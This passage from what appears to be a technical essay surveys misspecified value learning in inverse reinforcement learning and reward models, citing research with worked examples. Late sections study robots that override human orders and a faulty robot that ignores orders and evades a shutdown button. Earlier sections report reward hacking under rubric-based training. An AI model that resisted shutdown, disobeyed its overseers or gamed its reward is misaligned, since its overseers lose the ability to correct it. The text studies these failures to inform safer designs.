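The condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the agent can produce either three of one thing or one of the other, where the two things are cakes and deaths, and will learn which is easy before it acts. If it never asks about values, it produces three of the easy one, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source would tell it that the hard one is correct. It would then produce one of the hard one, for a utility of 1, so it avoids the source. The condition still holds, because the source is equally likely to name cakes or deaths, which keeps the expected value of each probability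 at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on any fact, such as "cakes are easy". Given that fact, the agent can predict that the source would name deaths, so it must already believe that deaths are correct, and it gains nothing by avoiding the source.

An agent that meets the stronger condition never avoids free information about its values and seeks it only to make better decisions. Armstrong says it is unclear how to build one, and that the condition may have to cover fewer facts to be usable. He offers a cruder design in which the agent follows one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. A constant compensates for the difference between what the agent could expect under u and under v, so it gains nothing by blocking or hurrying the switch. But this agent has no motive to find out what v should be, and it will sacrifice anything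 it may value later for a tiny gain in u now.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses a similar condition for agents that clarify their own values. It requires that an agent's present valuation of an act equal the valuation it expects to have after thinking the act through. The paper proves that, if the agent is unsure what it will conclude, thinking about its best option has positive expected value, not counting the time and other resources that thinking uses. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. The arborist might value "share the orange" at 5 because it covers two equally likely ways of sharing, one worth 8 and the other worth 2. Once she sees that she wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, she can propose the division worth 8, which suits the baker too. She gains by distinguishing options that she had lumped together.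 Armstrong's cake-or-death agent fails the requirement because it knows which way the answer would move its valuations, so the theorem gives it no reason to ask.

### Errors in the assumed link between values and behaviour

An agent that learns from behaviour needs a model of how people act on what they want. Other evidence may expose a mistake in this model if behaviour is only evidence for values. But if the correct utility function is defined as the one that best explains behaviour, the mistake becomes part of the definition, and no amount of evidence removes it.

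Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are roughly rational, and a common version assumes that they choose better options more often. If r(c) is the reward of choice c under some candidate, the probability that a person makes that choice is

exp(β · r(c)) / Σ_c′ exp(β · r(c′))

where a larger β means a more reliable chooser. The sum covers everything the person could have chosen, which is called the choice set. The agent sees the choice but usually has to guess the set.

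*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

A robot can even infer the opposite of a person's preference if it is wrong about which options the person had. Suppose it has two candidates, one that gains a point for each square of lava on a path and one that loses a point, with equal priors and β = 1. A person who dislikes lava can choose only between a path with five squares of lava and one with six, and takes the one with five. If the robot knows the real choice set, it gives "dislikes lava" a probability of 0.73. If it wrongly believes that the alternative had two squares, it gives "likes lava"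 a probability of 0.95. Freedman and colleagues found this reversal in simulated grids. It can happen when the person's real choice set lacks the best path and includes paths the robot doesn't know about, because the person's choice may then be the worst in the set the robot assumes.

Freedman and colleagues measured regret, the reward the robot lost by using the wrong choice set. In 24 trials with the kind of error that allows reversal, mean regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. When the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one the person lacked, the mean was 0.23 and the worst case 1.6. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes did no harm. For some kinds, they prove that gains and losses cancel on average. They suggest that designers assume a large choice set, which makes reversals less likely. A larger set would not have helped with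 the peanuts, where the assumed set was already too large.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that there is no useful worst-case limit on how far a small error in the whole model of human behaviour can mislead an agent. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the model but whose true reward is far from the one the agent infers. Real people are unlikely to depart from the model in this way, because the construction changes behaviour at exactly the actions the agent happens to observe.

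Hong and colleagues also prove that, under strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person. Strong log-concavity means roughly that raising the reward for an option never makes a person turn away from it. In simulations on grids, with people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning the task, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the reward shrank as the assumed model moved closer to this behaviour. The evidence is encouraging but comes from very small classes of reward functions. In the grids the only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal, and in Lunar Lander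 it was the position of the pad.

Results for larger classes are less reassuring. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which errors about how people act still give an inferred reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. If the agent assumes that people act optimally, it can tolerate no error. If it assumes the noisy model above, it can tolerate error as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. To rank all ways of behaving in the right order, and not just find the best, it can be wrong only about β.

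*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures errors on a scale from 0, for reward functions that rank all behaviour identically, to 1, for opposite rankings. It proves that the noisy model keeps the error below a chosen threshold exactly when the real person behaves as the model predicts for some reward function within that threshold of the true one. Behaviour close to the model's predictions doesn't guarantee a small error, because a person who slightly prefers tomatoes and one who slightly prefers flowers may act almost alike even though their preferences are opposite.

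Mistakes about how people discount the future can be just as damaging. A discount rate γ of 0.95 means that a reward loses 5% of its value with each step of delay. If we give every state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, the additions along any path cancel except for a fixed amount at the start, so they don't affect the behaviour of someone with that discount rate. But if the agent assumes 0.951 when the true rate is 0.95, the additions no longer cancel, and they leave an extra reward of 0.001 × Φ(s′) for reaching s′. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the agent may infer that the person has a wish worth a full point when they don't. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the mistake about the discount rate, the error can reach half of their scale. The same is true of small mistakes about what actions lead to.

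Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, since two reward functions with very small values can be close together yet rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that log-concavity remains largely unexamined. Their own theorems cover what an agent can guarantee, but not how often the bad cases arise. The discount-rate result also depends on the class containing reward functions with very large values of Φ. In their 2023 paper, they note that the problem disappears if every candidate rewards only a single transition between states, because the discount rate then doesn't affect which behaviour is best. A narrower class can therefore protect an agent from errors in its model of people, but only if the class still contains the true reward function.

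## Classes too narrow to contain the intended values

A class is misspecified if it contains neither V nor any candidate close enough to V to lead to good actions. The greenhouse assistant's class is misspecified if the owner cares about something that none of its three candidates includes. Suppose she also minds how much water the greenhouse draws from the village well, and flowers need a lot of water. V then gives 4 to plan A (tomatoes only), 8 to plan B (mixed planting) and −5 to plan C (flowers and seats).

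The assistant has already seen her sitting in the greenhouse once, which raised the probability of U3, the enjoyment candidate, to 0.7. The next evening she sits there again. Multiplying the candidates' current probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 by the same likelihoods as before and rescaling gives 0.02, 0.07 and 0.91.

| Plan | Expected utility after one evening | Expected utility after two evenings | Value under V |
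|---|---|---|---|
| A: tomatoes only | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4 |
| B: mixed planting | 6.2 | 6.1 | 8 |
| C: flowers and seats | 8.2 | 9.5 | −5 |

The assistant is now more confident in the worst plan. It is right that the owner enjoys sitting there, but none of its candidate utility functions takes the water into account.

More evidence cannot raise V's probability above zero, because a candidate missing from the class has a prior of zero. If the designers had included V as a fourth candidate, with an equal prior and the same likelihood as U3, the two evenings would have left V and U3 tied at 0.48 each. Even with that tie, plan B would average 7.0 and plan C 2.6, so the assistant would choose the plan the owner wants.

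### Where the probability goes instead

An agent's probabilities have to sum to one, so if V can't have any, the other candidates share it all. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out which of them get it. As observations accumulate, the posterior gathers on the candidates whose predictions come closest to what actually happens, even if every candidate is wrong. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

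D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

where P(y) is the real probability of observation y and Q(y) is the probability that a candidate gives it.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains where this measure comes from, using an agent that considers only A and B when the truth is C. Each observation multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of their likelihoods, so the logarithm of the odds changes by D(P‖B) − D(P‖A) on average. If A's predictions are closer to the truth, the odds in its favour grow without limit.

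Suppose the greenhouse owner sits there on half of all evenings, each independent of the others. The candidates predict 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so none is right, and their divergences from the truth are 0.51, 0.22 and 0.09. After 50 evenings, with the owner present on 25, an assistant that began with even odds between U3 and U2 favours U3 by about 900 to 1. But U3 predicted about 35 visits, and if it were correct, the chance of 25 or fewer would be only about 1 in 400. An assistant that only compares its candidates with one another never detects that U3 fits the data poorly.

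Berk also found that the posterior may not converge when several candidates are equally close, whereas with a correct model it converges on the true one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's result to classes too large to describe with a finite list of parameters. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), the theorem applies to "exogenous" learning, in which the learner's actions don't affect the data. An assistant no longer meets that condition once it has installed the seats.

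The theorem also covers the common method of fitting a reward function for a language model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisy model of choice restricted to two options. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves that the posterior settles on the best-fitting parameters even if no parameters describe people's choices correctly.

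The best-fitting reward in a class that is too narrow can reverse people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four possible answers, in two groups of two, where no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the pattern of people's choices. By the paper's measure, people lean towards the first group, but the best-fitting reward gives that group the lower average score.

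### When the best predictor has the wrong values

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A system that models the goal could predict all of them, but small errors in how it models the link between the task and the goal could bring it below 99%. The system with the wrong values would then be more accurate. Its mistake would show only if a shortcut to the goal appeared, when it would predict that the person would carry on with the boring task.

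More detailed data may not favour the right explanation. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that it would, since someone who studies for an exam goes about it differently from someone who studies for fun. But they note that in the history of language modelling, models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models based on tree structure, even though linguists had good reason to think that sentences have that structure.

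In one simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last. One learner assumes that she chooses rationally apart from random noise. After watching her delay for six days, it is very confident that finishing matters less to her than the effort it takes. Once she finishes, it attributes the delay to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second learner also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the present, and never becomes confident that finishing matters so little to her. Leaving out a hypothesis about how Alice decides therefore distorted the first learner's estimate of what she wants.

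The problem in their last example is harder to fix. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many imagined situations, so even unlimited data about them would not lead a standard algorithm to reject it. People who judge that Bob doesn't value smoking rely on their knowledge of addiction. A class could contain the correct account of Bob's values and the algorithm could still give that account little probability, because a criterion based on prediction doesn't favour an account for being correct.

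### What happens to variables the class leaves out

The owner was unlucky that the most enjoyable plan also used the most water, but luck would matter less with more plans to choose from. Soares compares the extreme values Russell warned of to linear programming, where the best solution lies at a corner of the space of possibilities. An optimiser picks the corner that scores highest on the variables in its goal, whatever values the other variables have there.

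Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot receives a utility function that covers only some of these attributes and keeps changing the world to increase that utility. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that its utility function includes, and get a higher score.

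Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers have the system optimise only revenue and quality. True utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level, and the same happens with every other pair. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18, and none can go below zero. The system ends with revenue and quality at about 7.07 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1.

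Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will drive true utility below any given level. This guarantee holds exactly when no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while true utility stays above some fixed level. They assume that the attributes always compete and that the robot never stops optimising. The robot would not drive down an omitted attribute that uses none of the same resources as the others, or that improves along with them.

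Averaging over many candidate utility functions does not make a value learner safer if every candidate omits water. The average then omits water too, whatever the candidates' probabilities, and the assistant will use any amount of water that slightly increases enjoyment.

Designers may not know what their class leaves out. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. In a simulation with every feature people considered relevant, the algorithm would have produced an oscillator. On real hardware, it instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

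### Tests of learned reward models

Developers usually train a language model on human preferences by first training a separate network, the reward model, to score answers as people would. A large network can represent a huge range of functions, so its failures often come from its data. But if it gives each answer a single score for everyone, it cannot represent the preferences of two users who want opposite things. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) calls the single score a misspecified objective and replaces it with a set of reward functions. These sets matched the split in people's judgements more closely than any single reward function could.

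Reward models do poorly when tested on varied preferences. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote 1,097 test cases covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, with prompts that convey different preferences. They tested 24 leading reward models, and the best of them picked the right response 49.27% of the time. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models that had scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on a standard benchmark. On subjective everyday preferences, all seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, so a high score on the standard benchmark was little help. Part of the reason they scored no higher is that people labeling preferences agree with each other only about 70 to 80% of the time.

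Omitted variables are easier to see in training with rubrics, where the reward comes from a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward it for avoiding something carried 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the "contains" criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the "avoids" criteria, down from 51.6%. The paper's explanation is that people can list what an answer should include but not every way it might be misleading, bloated or overconfident.

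In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), models trained on medical rubrics covered more of the listed points, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's by physicians' criteria not used in training. The rubric added up weighted criteria, so a model could make up for missing a critical point by meeting several easy ones. In medicine and dialogue, changing how the scores were combined, while keeping the wording of every criterion the same, changed how far quality collapsed. Requiring certain groups of criteria to be met together made answers more appropriate without reducing coverage. This suggests that a class can fail because of how it combines variables as well as which variables it includes. If a missed warning ruins an answer, no weighted sum of criteria is V.

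*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the effect of optimising such a reward. It splits the learned reward r into true acceptability q and a spurious feature s that people's choices happened to favour:

r = α · q + (1 − α) · s

Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales, where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. If α = 0.4, an acceptable answer without the spurious feature gets a reward of 0.4, and an unacceptable answer with the feature gets 0.6. If the two answers start at 50% each and λ = 0.1, training cuts the acceptable answer's probability to 12%. The reward may still have looked accurate beforehand if the spurious feature usually accompanied good answers in the training data.

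### Noticing that no candidate fits

An agent could also check whether any of its candidates explains the evidence well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, using a robot arm that carries a cup while a person corrects it by pushing. Suppose a woman pushes the arm sideways because it is too close to her, but the utility functions in the robot's class depend only on the cup's distance from the table. If the push also lowers the cup slightly, a robot that learns from every push will conclude that she wants the cup nearer the table.

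Their robot compares the force of the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. It estimates how efficient the person was by

β = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent and k is the number of dimensions of the push. Someone who wanted the cup lower would push straight down, so u would be close to u* and β would be high. A hard sideways push that barely lowers the cup gives a low β, which suggests that the person was correcting something else. The robot changes its weights in proportion to the probability that the correction concerned a feature it knows.

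Bobu and colleagues first recorded pushes from 12 people and confirmed that β was higher when the robot's class included the relevant feature. They then ran a study in which 12 participants corrected the arm while it learned. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. The class included the feature that needed correcting in only one task of each pair. Each participant tried both the new method and one that learned fully from every push.

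The new method had significantly lower regret when the class lacked the feature (p = 0.001), and the two methods did equally well when the class included it (p = 0.9991). Regret was measured by how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the correct path. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but their answers about whether the robot did the task as they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods. The new method kept the robot from learning something false, but it did not teach the robot what participants wanted.

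*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to complete demonstrations. The robot assigned joint probabilities to β and 19 ways of weighting three features (efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop), using β as its confidence in each weighting. Twelve people guided the robot's arm from a shelf to a table while trying to satisfy a particular preference.

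| What people tried to do | Was it in the class? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every candidate |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence that the laptop mattered, whenever the path happened to avoid it too |
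| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

In the third case, the robot mistook a bad class for a good one because the class included a feature correlated with the one people cared about. In the last case, it had trouble recognising a good class. The mathematically best path dropped straight to the tabletop and skimmed along it, but people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like noise.

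Bobu and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that a poor class can look like a good class with slightly noisy data. The problem gets worse as classes become more expressive, because a large class nearly always has some candidate that fits a given demonstration. Only plentiful and varied data can rule out every wrong candidate. The method also cannot tell a bad class from a bad model of how people act. The owner's 25 visits to the greenhouse might mean that U3 is wrong, or that U3 is right and someone who enjoys a greenhouse visits it less often than the designers assumed.

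Later robots use gaps in what they have learned to choose what to ask. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) finds features on which it has had too little guidance and requests demonstrations that target them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which comparisons to ask a person about. That method still learns weights for a fixed list of features, so its questions can determine how much a listed feature matters but can't reveal a missing one.

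### When a robot overrides orders

A robot that mistakes a person's reasons for noise may also decide not to obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives one order per round and can follow it or do something else. People sometimes give poor orders, so the robot estimates their preferences from past orders and takes the action that looks best. If its model is correct, the optimal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys.

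Milli and colleagues ran simulations with preferences over ten features and ten possible actions, and gave the robot either too many features or too few. With extra features, the robot still outperformed one that always obeyed, and it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the always-obedient robot. They conclude that designers who are unsure should include extra features.

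When a robot's model lacks a feature that people care about, an order given because of that feature can look like a mistake to the robot. In one example, three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features the robot knows. Whatever weights the robot assigns to these features, the middle action is never strictly the best. The robot will therefore not follow an order to take it, even though it might be the only action that spares the village well, a feature missing from the robot's model.

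Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. The most likely weights after a single order should nearly always make that order the best action, unless no weights can. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether this holds for each one. If too many orders fail this check, the robot assumes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In simulation, it did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when none were. But the simulated features were independent random numbers, so none resembled the laptop that misled Bobu and colleagues' robot.

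*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a robot with this sort of error is ordered to shut down. In the model, a parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a programming error has changed the sign, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

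The faulty robot prefers the risky action for either value of θ. It could learn the correct value from orders, but neither value would change its choice, so it ignores the orders. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to comply, since it values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more. It has no more reason to defer than an agent that has already learned everything it can from people. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, which reduces the expected value of running the system by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human does better by never switching it on.

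If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes the correct version shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing works if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it even slightly better off.

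Carey uses a sign error as his example for simplicity and says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. He argues that a robot designed to cope with some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction when it has another kind. He prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified module to one that works only if the entire prior and reward function are right.

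## Classes too wide to learn from

Designers who worry about leaving V out could put every utility function into the class. Such a class can't be misspecified, but an agent that uses it learns almost nothing, because for any conclusion it might draw about a new case, the class also contains functions that fit the same evidence and imply the opposite.

Suppose the greenhouse heater has ten settings and the owner considers each one either good or bad. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the settings, and an assistant with an unrestricted class treats each as a candidate. The owner tells it that settings 2 and 4 are bad and that 7 and 9 are good. This leaves 64 candidates, one for each way of labelling the other six settings. Setting 8 lies between two good settings and setting 3 lies between two bad ones, but each is good in exactly 32 of the 64 candidates. If the assistant started by treating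 all candidates as equally likely, it still gives every unlabelled setting a one-half chance of being good.

The same labels are much more informative in a smaller class. This table shows the probability that each unlabelled setting is good, assuming equal priors within each class.

| Unlabelled setting | Every function (1,024) | Good from some setting upwards (11) | Good within some range (56) |
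|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Candidates that fit the labels | 64 | 3 | 6 |

With the class of 11, the AI is certain that setting 10 is good, because none of the candidates allows for a greenhouse that is too hot. If setting 10 would kill the seedlings, V isn't in that class. With the class of 56, the AI is unsure about setting 10 but can still tell whether settings 1, 3 and 8 are good.

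With the unrestricted class, the assistant can at least stay at setting 7 or 9, which it knows to be good. A value learner of Dewey's kind can't do even that, because its candidate utility functions score complete histories, and no complete history happens twice. Every plan therefore leads to an unlabelled history, and under a uniform prior over all ways of labelling histories good or bad, every plan gets the same score.

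### A utility function for any behaviour

Watching people doesn't narrow the unrestricted class much either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a reward function that makes any behaviour optimal. It gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The version for complete histories is

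U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the person would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

If the greenhouse owner leaves the door open on frosty nights, this function assigns the highest utility to leaving it open, and an assistant that adopted the function would want her to continue. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with the claim that someone maximises some utility function over histories, so a learner that assumes only this can't discover that leaving the door open was a mistake.

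### Differences that no amount of data reveals

V is identifiable if enough evidence would single it out within the class. When Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Ng formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they recognised that behaviour usually doesn't identify a reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) recounts how Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions fit a person's behaviour if the person acts optimally and rewards depend only on the state of the world. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Early algorithms chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but the data give no reason to prefer that function to the others that fit.

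Not every ambiguity matters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Whatever the designers want to compute from the learned reward, such as the best way to behave, is another function, g. The ambiguity is harmless if

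f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions in the class. The table gives some of their results for unlimited data from a person who behaves exactly as the agent assumes.

| What the agent observes | What stays hidden | Is it enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any difference that leaves the best actions unchanged, such as how bad the other actions are | Yes, but usually not to rank the rest |
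| Noisy choices of action in every situation | Additions of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results | Yes, and also to rank all ways of behaving |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for events that can't happen | Yes |
| Perfectly reliable comparisons of the same kind | The overall scale, and in some environments everything except order and sign | Not always, if results depend on chance |

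Noisy comparisons reveal more about a person's values than perfectly reliable ones. The walker's values for staying dry without the umbrella, carrying it, and getting wet were either 10, 5 and 0 or 8, 4 and 2. Someone who always picks the better of two outcomes makes the same choices in both cases. Under the noisy model with β = 1, the walker would choose carrying the umbrella over getting wet 99.3% of the time with the first set of values and 88.1% with the second, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the values of the two outcomes are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of mistake carry no such information.

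The data can also miss situations that a competent person avoids. If the agent sees only optimal behaviour, the data barely constrain the rewards of states that such behaviour never reaches. An owner who always closes the vents before a frost never shows what she would want done with frozen plants.

### Harmless ambiguity in a new environment

Suppose a mixed bag of bulbs produces red or white flowers with equal probability. The owner might value red at 10 and white at 0, both at 5, or red at 0 and white at 10. Planting the bag has an expected reward of 5 in all three cases, so her choices about the bag can't show which is right. An assistant that guesses wrong still makes good decisions about it. But if the supplier changes the mixture to nine red bulbs in ten, planting it is worth 9, 5 or 1, and a wrong guess can lead to bad decisions.

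Giving her a bag of purely red bulbs doesn't settle the question in the class that Skalse and colleagues study, where a reward can depend on the state, the action and the result together. A red flower from the red bag can then have a different value from a red flower from the mixed bag. In a narrower class, where a red flower has the same value whichever bag it came from, her noisy choices between the two bags would reveal whether she prefers red.

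The wide class gives no protection against small changes either. It contains a candidate that values red at 505 and white at −495 when they come from the mixed bag. With equal odds the average is still 5, but with odds of 51 to 49 in favour of red it is 15. Skalse and Abate prove that after even a slight change in the probabilities of an action's results, two reward functions that no behaviour could have distinguished before can rank behaviour in opposite ways. A change in the discount rate can have the same effect. Limiting candidates to rewards that depend only on the state and the action removes the ambiguity in the bulb example, but then no candidate can directly reward one result of an action over another.

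More varied data can help. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone, provided each reveals something the other hides. In any one environment, most of the sources they study hide similar things, so they see more promise in watching people across several environments. An owner who has planted mixtures with several different odds has shown much more about which colour she prefers.

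### When the agent doesn't know how people choose

Those results all assume that the agent knows how a person's values lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. Their argument starts from the premise that behaviour has two hidden causes, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is everything that turns values into actions, including skill, habits and biases. If π is the person's complete way of acting, then

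p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann give the agent perfect knowledge of π, the person's policy, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation. Watching the person in more environments therefore can't help it. The agent still has to split π into a planner and a reward function, and any reward function is compatible with π, because it can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

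Suppose the greenhouse owner tends to drown her seedlings. Each row of this table explains all her behaviour equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant that adopts these values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy seedlings | Fairly well, but she overestimates how much water they need | Water them less |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Have no preference between any two plans |
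| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Help her to go on overwatering |
| To do anything except what she does | As badly as possible | Stop her from doing whatever she would have done |
| Sickly seedlings | As in the first row, but with every goal reversed | Harm the seedlings |

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. A program that produces any planner and reward function that fit needs only one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce π. A few more instructions turn π into the second, third or fourth row. The degenerate explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the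 last row is about as simple as the first.

Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. If the extra instructions take 40 bits and each bit halves an explanation's prior, the sensible explanation could still be favoured by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, to one if it happened to be the shortest. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture.

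Their evidence for the conjecture is that human biases are systematic and detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, and may change their minds if the questions come in a different order. Choosing one sensible division of π therefore takes information that π doesn't contain. People have also looked for a simple rule for separating values from mistakes for a very long time without finding one. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but we don't know how much longer the sensible explanation is.

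Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Program length depends on the programming language, and a designer could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting running time as well as length leaves the "fixed habit" explanation as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward still allows some degenerate explanations, since each has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two to be similarly complex excludes the simplest degenerate explanations, but not mixtures that use one in some situations and another in the rest.

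How much harm follows depends on the prior. If an assistant gave the first and last rows equal probability, the two reward functions would cancel, and it would be indifferent to whether the seedlings lived. An assistant that favoured the last row would harm them, and nothing the owner did could change which row it favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, without assumptions about the planner, whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

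Paul Christiano makes a related point with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences, and asks for any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this version unsolved. A system that only copies the table will be no better at growing seedlings than the owner. To do better on her behalf, it must know which entries are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Observing more behaviour therefore doesn't address the difficulty that Christiano considers central.

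### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must supply "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values or rationality that observing behaviour cannot establish. A value criterion that refers to behaviour is indefinite without some of these. The assumptions might be fairly modest. If designers assume only that people serve their own values better than random actions would, they exclude the second, fourth and fifth rows of the table. The third row remains, because the owner's behaviour is perfect by its standard. Designers can exclude it by restricting the class to candidates that score the state of the greenhouse and not her actions. Many less extreme errors remain, such as an explanation that is right about her taste in tomatoes but treats her forgetfulness as a dislike of cucumbers.

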